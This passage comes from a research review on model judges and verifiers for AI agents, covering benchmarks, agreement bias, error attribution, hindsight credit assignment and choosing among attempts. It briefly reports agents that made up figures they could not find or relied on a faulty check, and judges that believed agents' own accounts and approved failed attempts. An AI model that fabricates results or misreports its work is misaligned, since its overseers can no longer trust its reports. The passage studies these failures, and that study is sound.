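| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 70% / 89% | 63% / 86% | 63% / 56% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 81% / 58% | 75% / 52% | 90% / 17% |

On WorkArena++, WebJudge approved only 10 attempts, 9 of which had succeeded, and rejected 43 others that had also succeeded. A developer with plenty of attempts to choose from might accept losing those successes to get cleaner training data, but WebJudge's approval rate would greatly understate how often agents succeed.

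### State that the judge can't see

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge with hard-coded checkers on 120 desktop tasks. The checkers are programs that read an application's state directly, for example from saved files, databases or a browser's debugging tools. Human annotators labelled the same attempts, and the judge and the checkers used the same checklist for each task. The checkers matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%), and the judge matched it on 95 (79%).

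The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence. It then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could request more. But a screenshot may barely show an important mistake. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the result looks nearly right. A wrong setting may be in a collapsed panel, and most of a terminal's output may have scrolled out of view. A program can check the cells, settings or output files directly.

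The difference was much smaller on single checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the programs and 92.2% for the judge. Tasks average about seven items, and an attempt must pass all of them, so a few errors per hundred items can change many verdicts on whole tasks.

The benchmark also favours the programs. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks because code couldn't reliably check them. For instance, a program may not be able to check whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. The researchers also used a model's verdicts to find errors in the programs. In 450 trial runs, the model and the program disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of those. Repairs raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before that, the programs were only about six percentage points ahead of the judge.

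Another remedy for missing state is to let the judge gather evidence itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 trajectories covering web research, files and databases, and office programs. For web research, the judge could search online. For the other tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge explore it with tools. They report F1, which combines precision and recall into one score.

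| F1 | Trajectory only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, all tasks | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, Postgres databases | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all tasks | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, all tasks | 75.1 | – |

Both models improved by about 13 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro without them. This is good evidence that many wrong verdicts come from missing information, and not only from poor reasoning. More reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 with medium reasoning effort but 73.8 with high effort.

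However, F1 can make a lenient judge look more accurate than it is. About half of the database attempts had succeeded, so a judge that approved every attempt would get an F1 of about 67 on them, the same as GPT-5-mini with tools.

A judge with tools can inspect the environment itself, for example by opening a microwave that the agent never opened. But it has to decide where to look, so it is doing some acting as well as judging. Its results are therefore better evidence of how to build a better judge than of reading a trajectory being easier than producing one.

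### Long records

Operator's trajectories often contain more than 100 screenshots. Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with two older judges, one that reads every screenshot, which can overload the model, and one that reads only the last and misses what happened earlier. With GPT-4o as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's attempts, compared with 76.7% for the judge that reads every screenshot and 71.7% for the one that reads only the last. Both older judges became much less accurate as trajectories grew longer, whereas WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

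Extra information can lower a judge's precision even when the record is short. In one of Lù and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree and 62.1% with both. Without either view of the final page, its precision was still 60.7%.

Three of the six agents on Online-Mind2Web took nearly twice as many steps when they failed as when they succeeded, because they repeated actions or got stuck on pop-up windows. A judge could therefore do fairly well by rejecting long attempts without understanding them. To make length less informative, Shi and colleagues chose some long successes and short failures for their office tasks.

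### Unclear success criteria

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest item of some kind, and the agent buys the first search result without comparing prices. If that item happens to be the cheapest, a program that checks the order will correctly count the attempt as a success, since the agent reached its goal. A judge may reject it because the agent never confirmed the price. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case but argues that the program is too lenient, since the same behaviour would fail on another day.

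Giving models written criteria hasn't reliably improved their verdicts on agents. When Andrade and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an existing set of criteria for VisualWebArena tasks, its accuracy was 66%, versus 65% without them. With the criteria, it caught more failures but also rejected more successes.

In *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a model write criteria for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged slightly worse with these criteria than without them. The researchers suggest that criteria define success but don't specify where to find the evidence. For example, a judge may be given the criterion that a report must contain correct totals and still approve the report without opening the file.

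A written inspection procedure raised the same judge's accuracy from 43.8% to 58.6%, with gains in seven of nine subject areas. The judge plans what to check, where to look and what would count as proof, then records its findings before giving a verdict. An automated process had revised the procedure in response to mistakes on a separate set of trajectories.

### A tendency to approve

Those accuracies are low for a yes-or-no question. Han and colleagues tested judges on 203 attempts at 14 tasks in areas such as finance, robotics and software engineering. Both the agents and the judges could read "skills", which are written instructions for a kind of task. Each task's checking program labelled the attempts as successes or failures. The published rates imply that 47 attempts succeeded and 156 failed.

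| Judge | Successes approved (of 47) | Failures approved (of 156) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 80 | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 106 | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 124 | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, inspecting files with tools | 38 | 105 | 43.8% |
| The same, with the inspection procedure | 34 | 71 | 58.6% |
| Always answering "failure" | 0 | 0 | 76.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved four fifths of the failed attempts. Only 26% of the attempts it approved had succeeded, barely more than the 23% success rate across all attempts. GPT-5.2 was less lenient but no more useful, since it approved failures slightly more often than successes. Access to the files helped little without the inspection procedure, unlike in the office tasks that Shi and colleagues tested, so a judge may need to know what to check in the files as well as have access to them.

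Labeling errors may explain part of this leniency. If these checking programs are as strict as those in AgentRewardBench, which rejected 44% of the attempts that experts accepted, some of the approved attempts they labeled as failures were successes. But 124 wrong approvals are probably too many for labeling errors alone to explain.

Andrade and colleagues call this tendency agreement bias. They tested 14 models and settings as judges on about 1,300 attempts, made by Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena and by the computer-use agent UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld. The judges saw every screenshot and action but none of the agent's own text. The correct labels came from the benchmarks' programs, and the researchers fixed clear errors in the VisualWebArena labels before using them.

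| Judge | Successes approved | Failures caught | Successes approved, two-step method | Failures caught, two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The bias was worse for weaker judges and for attempts by stronger agents. It also persisted when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so a model's preference for its own work can't be the main cause.

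Taking a majority vote among eight answers barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash detect failures on VisualWebArena. It caught 48% of them, compared with 47% when it answered once. If a model is more likely than not to approve a failed attempt, a majority vote will usually approve it too. The choice of labels mattered more. The judge caught 36% of failures when it could answer only "success" or "failure", and 47% when it could also answer "partial success".

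The two-step method in the table improved every model tested. The model is first given only the instruction and the opening screen, and describes what doing the task properly would involve. It then judges the attempt using this description. If it writes the description after seeing the attempt, it tends to describe whatever the agent did. The improvement suggests that the models could often identify what success required but, without this method, didn't apply it when judging a plausible attempt.

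WebJudge with o4-mini and the Qwen3.5-27B judge in *StructAgent* erred towards strictness, rejecting more successes than they approved failures. Both list the task's requirements before looking for evidence that each was met, which may make them stricter. In *Are We Done Yet?* (2025), vision-language models judged computer-use attempts with consistently high accuracy against human labels, and their feedback raised agents' success rates by up to 61% in relative terms. The agents that failed most often gained the most, perhaps because their failures were easier to spot.

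Finally, judges often believe an agent's own account of what it did, even when the rest of the record contradicts it.

### One model as agent and judge

Most of these results don't show whether judging is easier than acting for a given model. Xue and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Han and colleagues check judges' verdicts against those of people or programs, and their figures can't be used to compare a model's accuracy as a judge with its success as an agent.

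In Andrade and colleagues' figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks. When it judged those same attempts, it was right 65% of the time, or 70% with its thinking mode on. Always answering "failure" would have been right 53% of the time. The table uses the model's error rates as a judge to estimate what would happen if a developer kept only the attempts the model approved.

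| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Accuracy | Success rate after filtering (47% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65% | about 60% |
| Thinking mode | 70% | about 64% |
| Two-step method | 76% | about 72% |

By this measure the gap is positive, at 13 to 25 points. It may be smaller within a single task, because each task had only one attempt.

The verdicts were less useful while the agent was still working. In a separate experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the attempt whenever the agent declared itself finished, and sent the agent back to work with feedback if the task seemed incomplete. This raised the success rate only from 45% to 46%, because the judge accepted too many failed attempts. The two-step method raised the rate to 54%.

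GPT-4o also served as both agent and judge in AgentRewardBench. It completed 42% of the WebArena tasks. The published rates imply that it correctly judged about 81% of all four agents' WebArena attempts, compared with 62% for always answering "failure". It judged 48% of its own VisualWebArena attempts successful, but only 36% were, so at least a quarter of those success verdicts were wrong.

### Estimates before and after an attempt

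If hindsight makes judging easier, a model should estimate an attempt's chance of success more accurately after the attempt than before it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require an agent to make substantial changes to a software project. The same model wrote the changes and, in separate sessions, estimated the probability of success.

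For its estimate before the attempt, the model could read the task and the project's files. For its estimate afterwards, it could also read the finished changes. Kaddour and colleagues also tested a variant of the later estimate in which they prompted the model to look for bugs first. They measured how well the estimates separate successes from failures using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

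| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and all three separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, that hindsight should improve their judgment. With 100 tasks, the uncertainty on each AUROC is more than 0.1 in either direction, so the differences aren't statistically significant.

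The model may have misjudged attempts because the finished code drew its attention away from difficulties it had identified earlier. This seems to have happened in a task that involved adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need the exact name of an internal option. After reading the finished code, which looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the attempt had failed.

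The experiment provides only limited evidence about the hypothesis. When the model made its later estimate, it could read the changed code but couldn't run it or see any test results, so it lacked the main benefit of hindsight. The task was also closer to checking a written plan than to judging a trajectory.

The earlier estimate can reflect only how hard the task is, so it would be the same for every attempt at that task and couldn't help anyone choose between them. When each task has only one attempt, a model can score fairly well just by knowing which tasks are hard. A test with several attempts at each task would show whether reading the result adds anything beyond knowing the task's difficulty.

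Each model also gave estimates partway through, when it could see the agent's actions and their results so far. Three quarters of the way through an attempt, AUROC was 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only Gemini did better than it had before the attempt. The other two models' estimates of success fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed.

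Looking for bugs brought the average estimates closer to the true success rates. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by nearly the same amount on successes (11 points) and failures (12 points), which a simple numerical correction could also do. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, so its search may have found real faults. In one failed attempt, an agent had added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue's code. The ordinary review gave the change an 85% chance of being right. The review that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and put the chance at 25%.

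## Judging single steps: finding errors and assigning credit

Suppose an agent is told to cool a mug and put it in a cabinet, but the mug in the cabinet is still warm when the agent finishes. A judge can reject this attempt from the final state alone. Finding the step that caused the failure is harder, because the judge has to work out whether the agent would have succeeded if it had acted differently at that step. The record shows only the results of the actions the agent took, so the judge has to predict how the environment would have responded to a different action, even though judging a finished attempt was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

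### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formally define which mistake is to blame for a failed attempt. A mistake at step t is a decisive error if the attempt would have succeeded with the same steps before t, a correct action at t, and later actions adjusted to be correct too. They blame the earliest decisive error in the attempt.

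Which step counts as the error depends on how we treat the actions after it. Suppose the agent opens an empty drawer at step 2, which does no harm, and walks past the fridge at step 7. If we correct every action from step 2 onwards, the attempt succeeds, so under a literal reading of the definition, opening the drawer counts as the error. If we correct only step 7 and leave the later actions unchanged, the agent reaches the fridge but doesn't cool the mug, so step 7 doesn't count as the error.

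One could instead let the agent continue by itself from the corrected step. The blame for a mistake is then the difference between the agent's chances of success with and without the correction. If the agent succeeds in 70% of reruns with the correction and 10% without it, the mistake reduced its chance of success by 60 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues had three experts read 184 logs and pick the mistake they considered most serious in each. The experts spent 84 hours on this, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and settled those by discussion. Even an excellent judge would probably disagree with some of the labels.

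### Finding the decisive step

The resulting benchmark, Who&When, contains logs of failed attempts to answer questions by 127 systems, each a team of several GPT-4o agents. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. Researchers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand, and its logs have up to 130 steps.

GPT-4o was also the judge. It read the whole log at once, checked it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged to contain the error. The table shows its accuracy when it wasn't given the right answer to the user's question.

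| Method | Right agent, assembled systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, assembled systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Without the right answer to the question, every method found the decisive step in the assembled systems less often than a random guess would. Providing the answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy on these systems to 25.5%. On Magentic-One, the best accuracy was 8.8%, or about five logs.

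Naming the agent at fault is easier, partly because there are only a few to choose from. The agents' roles also give a clue. In Magentic-One, decisive errors came most often from the web-browsing agent, and GPT-4o blamed that agent most often with all three methods. Zhang and colleagues compare their results with random guessing but not with always blaming the web-browsing agent, so the scores may partly reflect which agent has the hardest job.

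When GPT-4o read the whole log, its answer was within five steps of the expert's in 43% of Magentic-One's failures, but accuracy on the exact step fell almost to zero in the longest logs. Reasoning models didn't solve the problem. When working through the log step by step, OpenAI's o1 found 13.8% of Magentic-One's decisive steps and DeepSeek-R1 found 6.9%.

### Finding every error

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a judge has to find the spans of an agent's record that contain errors and name the type of each error. A span is a part of the record, such as one call to a language model or a tool. The judge doesn't have to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 records of agents that researched questions from the GAIA benchmark or fixed software bugs from SWE-bench.

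An error counts here even if it did no harm. The researchers gave the coding agent extra rules, such as a limit on how much text it could print, to provoke more errors. An agent that prints too much has made an error, but correcting the error might not change the outcome.

The records are also very long, averaging about 290,000 tokens for GAIA and 620,000 for SWE-bench. Three of the eight models tested couldn't fit the SWE-bench records into their input. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench for getting both the span and the type right.

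Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) at Deepchecks, a company that evaluates AI systems, report much higher scores in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. Their method has GPT-5.4 judge each span separately, adds checks of the whole record, and translates the findings into TRAIL's error types.

| Judge | Right span, GAIA | Right span, SWE-bench | Right span and type, GAIA | Right span and type, SWE-bench |
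|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole record | 54.6% | 23.8% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole record | 25.9% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, whole record | 29.2% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 86.0% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they read the whole record, but GPT-5.4 did far better when it judged one span at a time. It could evidently recognise many errors that it failed to find in a long record.

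Part of the difficulty may be in copying the spans' identifiers, which are long strings of random characters. Madvil and colleagues score a judge's choice of spans by the share of flagged spans that the annotators also marked. Since 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans contain an error, flagging spans at random would score about 29% overall. GPT-5.4 scored 7.0% on SWE-bench, far below that, although it was fairly good at naming the types of error in those records. It may have miscopied the identifiers. A judge that reads one span at a time doesn't have to cite an identifier.

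The labels are also inconsistent. In one record, an agent repeatedly calls a scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators twice blamed the tool call and twice blamed the model output that produced it, so a judge that always blamed the model output would lose points where the annotators blamed the tool call.

Judging step by step helped much less in Who&When, where it raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 8.7% to 14.2%. GPT-4o is an older model, but the task is also different. A judge can spot a malformed command by reading one step, but to decide whether that command caused the failure, it has to consider everything else the agent did or could have done.

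In another of Madvil and colleagues' examples, an agent has to find two figures in a YouTube video. It fails to scroll the page, never finds the figures and makes them up. Inventing them is a serious error, but it didn't cause the failure, because the attempt would also have failed if the agent had admitted that it hadn't found them. Correct scrolling might have saved the attempt, but only if the figures were on the page.

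### Crediting steps in hindsight

Training an agent also requires deciding which steps deserve credit for a success. When the only reward comes at the end, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent searches five useless drawers and then cools the mug, GRPO reinforces the searching as much as the cooling.

Hindsight credit assignment, a theory from 2019, addresses this by comparing an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. For an action a in situation s, and an attempt that either succeeds or fails, the ratio is

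P(a | s, success) / P(a | s)

By Bayes' rule, this equals P(success | s, a) / P(success | s). It is above 1 if the action made success more likely.

For example, an agent holding a warm mug might go to the fridge 20% of the time and straight to the cabinet 80% of the time. It succeeds 60% of the time after going to the fridge and 10% of the time after going to the cabinet (by coming back to the fridge later). Overall, it succeeds in 20% of attempts, and it went to the fridge in 60% of those successes and straight to the cabinet in the other 40%. The ratio is therefore 60/20 = 3 for the fridge and 40/80 = 0.5 for the cabinet.

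The exact ratio would show how much an action changed the agent's chance of success, without reruns. But it requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in successful attempts, so methods for language models use an estimate.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, get this estimate from the agent's own model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the final outcome to the prompt and measures how probable the model then finds the action that the agent took. Call this score h_t for step t. It is a geometric mean over the action's tokens, so long actions aren't at a disadvantage. The weight for the step is

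HCAPO weight = h_t / (average h in the attempt)

HCAPO keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2. In theory, the calculation should divide by the action's probability when the outcome isn't given. Tan and colleagues argue that averaging over all possible outcomes would give that probability, but they average over the steps of one attempt, which gives a different quantity.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, calculate the missing score, p_t, by measuring the same action's probability without the outcome in the prompt:

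u_t = h_t / p_t

RELACE weight = u_t / (average u in the attempt)

This weight also has upper and lower limits. The following invented example shows both weights before the limits apply.

| Action in a successful attempt | Score without outcome (p) | Score with outcome (h) | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the fridge | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Cool the mug | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
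| Open a drawer | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

HCAPO gives the most credit to cooling the mug, which the model was likely to choose anyway. RELACE gives the most to going to the fridge, because that action became twice as probable when the model was given the outcome.

Both methods discount the attempt's final reward by the number of steps remaining, then multiply it by the weight. RELACE then compares the result with the results for other actions that agents took in the same observed situation. This comparison comes from GiGPO, an older method that uses rewards without hindsight weights.

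Scoring actions this way takes little computation because the model reads them without generating any text. The scoring accounted for 8.3% of HCAPO's training time.

### What the training gains show

The models trained in both papers were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows success rates in percent and lists each method under the baselines from the same paper.

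| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as Tan and colleagues report it | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, as Tan and colleagues report it | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GRPO, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi report it | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi report it | 90.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
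| RELACE | 96.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 82.3 |

RELACE has the highest scores, but its baselines are higher too. With the smaller model on WebShop, HCAPO beats its GRPO baseline by 11.7 points and RELACE beats its own by 8.1.

These gains show that the weights are useful for training, but they are weak evidence that the model judges steps accurately. GiGPO achieves much of the improvement over GRPO without any model judgments. HCAPO's advantage over GiGPO on ALFWorld is less than one point, and its results vary by two to four points between runs. RELACE's advantage is larger, at three to six points across the two benchmarks.

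Tan and colleagues also noticed that the model rated cleaning an object as useful but sometimes gave low scores to the steps that made it possible, such as walking to a place or opening something. Averaging each step's credit with that of the next step raised the 7B model's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, but barely helped the smaller model.

Other parts of the two methods limit the harm from wrong scores. Both ignore negative corrections in successful attempts. A failed attempt gets zero reward, so its weighted reward is zero at every step, whatever the hindsight scores are. The weights therefore can't identify which step caused a failure, the task that Who&When tests.

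Some evidence suggests that the weights contain real information. On WebShop, the 1.5B model reached 73.8% with GiGPO, 75.8% with hindsight scores added, and 79.4% with RELACE's full ratio. Agents trained with HCAPO also took about 5.8 steps per WebShop attempt, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, as one would expect if useless steps got less credit. But discounting could also have contributed to the shorter attempts, since it gives the early steps of a short success more credit than those of a long one.

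A more direct test would shuffle the weights among the steps of each attempt and train again. If the agent improved just as much, the gains couldn't have come from judging the right steps. Another test would compare the weights with the results of rerunning attempts from individual steps. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that the weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution", and leave for future work the question of how the weights relate to an action's usefulness. The same question applies to Li and colleagues' relevance marks.

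### Scoring steps without hindsight

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score actions without using the outcome or asking a model for a verdict. They compare how probable an action is for a model after reinforcement learning, π*, and for the reference version it started from, π_ref:

progress advantage = β · log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. An action's score is 0.69β if training doubled its probability, for example from 20% to 40%, and −0.69β if training halved it.

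The reasoning starts from the best policy that this kind of training can reach:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected value after taking the action, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives a progress advantage of Q(s, a) − β log Z(s). The term β log Z(s) equals V(s), the expected value in that situation before choosing an action. The progress advantage therefore measures how much better the action is than the policy's average result from that situation, much like the rerun test for blame.

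This is exactly true only for a perfectly trained model and its true reference. Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of their models, so Oh and colleagues mostly use the public base model as a stand-in. They tested the effect of this substitution on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by using the score to pick one of 128 attempts. They picked a successful attempt for all 64 starting positions with the true reference, but did only 4.1 points better than picking at random with the base model.

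For Who&When, Oh and colleagues took the lowest-scoring step as the decisive error. On Magentic-One's failures, this method was about as accurate as AgenTracer, a model that other researchers had trained on some 2,500 failures with labelled steps. Oh and colleagues didn't run a prompted judge on this test.

They did compare how well their score and a prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted whether whole attempts had succeeded. The attempts come from τ²-bench, where agents serve airline or shop customers. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

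| Agent's model | Airline: Sonnet 4.6 | Airline: progress advantage | Shop: Sonnet 4.6 | Shop: progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 0.615 | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.726 | 0.720 | 0.899 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.519 | 0.739 | 0.864 | 0.715 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.715 | 0.799 | 0.656 | 0.664 |

Progress advantage did better for three of the four models on airline tasks, and Sonnet 4.6 did better for three of the four on shop tasks. The comparison is biased towards progress advantage, because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the token scores and used the best one for each result. When they used a single method for all results, Sonnet 4.6 ranked higher overall. The airline results are also uncertain, since there are only 50 airline tasks.

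Progress advantage scores each action using only the text that came before it. It therefore uses what the model learned about choosing actions, and its airline results suggest that some of this knowledge also helps judge attempts.

The two settings may differ because shop tasks often end with one action that settles the outcome, such as processing a return, so a prompted judge can concentrate on that action. Success in the airline tasks depends more on whether the agent applied the company's rules correctly throughout a long conversation.

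## Choosing among several attempts at an agent task

A developer who can run an agent several times on the same task has to decide which result to use. This gives a practical test of the gap. Collect k attempts at each task, let a verifier choose one, and compare the success rate of the chosen attempts with two other figures: the average attempt's success rate, which random choice would match, and the oracle's, which is the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt. The difference between the average and the oracle is the headroom, the most that choosing well could add. The share of it that a verifier recovers is

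headroom recovered = (chosen − average) / (oracle − average)

In the two-attempt example from the first section, the average success rate was 40%, the oracle reached 64%, and the verifier's choices succeeded 54.4% of the time. The verifier recovered 14.4 of the 24 percentage points between the average and the oracle, or 60%. Random choice would score zero on this measure, and a verifier that picks failed attempts more often than chance would score below zero.

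All the candidates are attempts at the same task, so a verifier can't score well just by predicting which tasks are hard, which was possible in several of the audits of model judges.

### Scores that don't tie

A verifier can't choose between two attempts if it gives them the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues studied this problem in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) using Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. When a model judge gave whole-number scores, 26.7% of its comparisons were ties.

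These ties hide information that the model has. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an ordinary judge reports only the most probable score. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 2. An ordinary judge scores both attempts 5, but their expected scores are 4.6 and 3.8. Kwok and colleagues use the expected score:

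score = average over criteria and repeats of Σ p(g) · g

Here p(g) is the probability that the model assigns to score g. The scale has 20 levels, and the model scores each attempt separately on three criteria: whether it met every requirement, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then confirmed that the two outputs matched. Another stopped waiting and ran the original query on an altered copy of the database, where it would finish faster. This second agent's solution failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the faulty check but called it a minor difference. The table shows how Gemini scored the two attempts in 100 runs.

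| Scoring method | Success scored higher | Tie | Failure scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

With ties broken at random, the ordinary judge would be right in about 56 runs, so the finer score is still an improvement. But the finer score also ranks the failure first in 23 runs, which the ordinary judge never did.

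Across many pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the successful one higher 73.1% of the time with one score token and 77.5% of the time with 20. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Most of that gain came from the first few repeats, because averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. Using any one of the three criteria gave 75% to 76% accuracy, and using all three gave 78.3%.

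### Results on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified

For the main test on Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues collected five attempts per task by GPT-5.5 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare them in pairs. To limit the number of comparisons, Gemini first compared each attempt with only two others. Each attempt appeared first in one comparison and second in the other, which cancelled any preference for a position. Gemini then compared the leading attempts with the rest.

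They also tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues that an agent must fix. Three different models each produced one candidate per issue. The table also includes a test from *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026). In this test, GPT-4o answers questions about spatial scenes after exploring imagined views, and a verifier chooses among five such explorations.

| Candidates | Average | Chosen | Oracle | Headroom recovered |
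|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2: five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified: one attempt each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Spatial questions: five explorations by GPT-4o | 70.0% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 41% |

The verifier did better than random choice in all three tests, but it closed less than half of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the best attempt. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini closed 36% of this gap when it chose among its own answers to competition problems.

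The gains on agent tasks are small in absolute terms. On Terminal-Bench, the 3.4-point gain amounts to three more tasks, while perfect choices would have added eight. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier's choices solved seven more issues (1.4 points) than the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 76.8% by itself.

Choosing among attempts has more room to help when the agent is weaker. On a pool of 20 attempts per task with an average success rate of 52.6%, choosing one by comparing every pair raised the success rate to 67.4%. A version of the tournament with about a quarter fewer comparisons reached 67.1%.

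Kwok and colleagues also report an oracle figure of 98.9% for Terminal-Bench V2. This is the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt on the public leaderboard, which includes many models and agent designs. It is the upper limit for a verifier that chooses from the entire leaderboard, but the verifier in the table chose among only five attempts by GPT-5.5 and so couldn't exceed 92.1%. Putting 98.9% into the formula with the other Terminal-Bench figures would give 22% instead of 38%, but that result would be meaningless because the average and the oracle would describe different sets of attempts.

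### Choosing among a model's own attempts

In the Terminal-Bench test, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved the results of a newer one by judging its attempts, so the gain is unlikely to come from a more capable judge. This fits the idea that judging takes less skill than acting. But the test doesn't show how well Gemini 2.5 Flash judges compared with how well it acts, because Flash made none of the attempts.

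*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a closer test from the software release accompanying Kwok and colleagues' work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the benchmark, then chose one attempt per task. Its choices solved about 78 tasks, and the oracle solved 86. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks and all five failed on 3, so the choice mattered only for the other 36, of which the model got about 28 right. If half of the attempts at those 36 tasks succeeded, random choice would have solved 18, and the model would have recovered about 56% of the headroom between random choice and the oracle.

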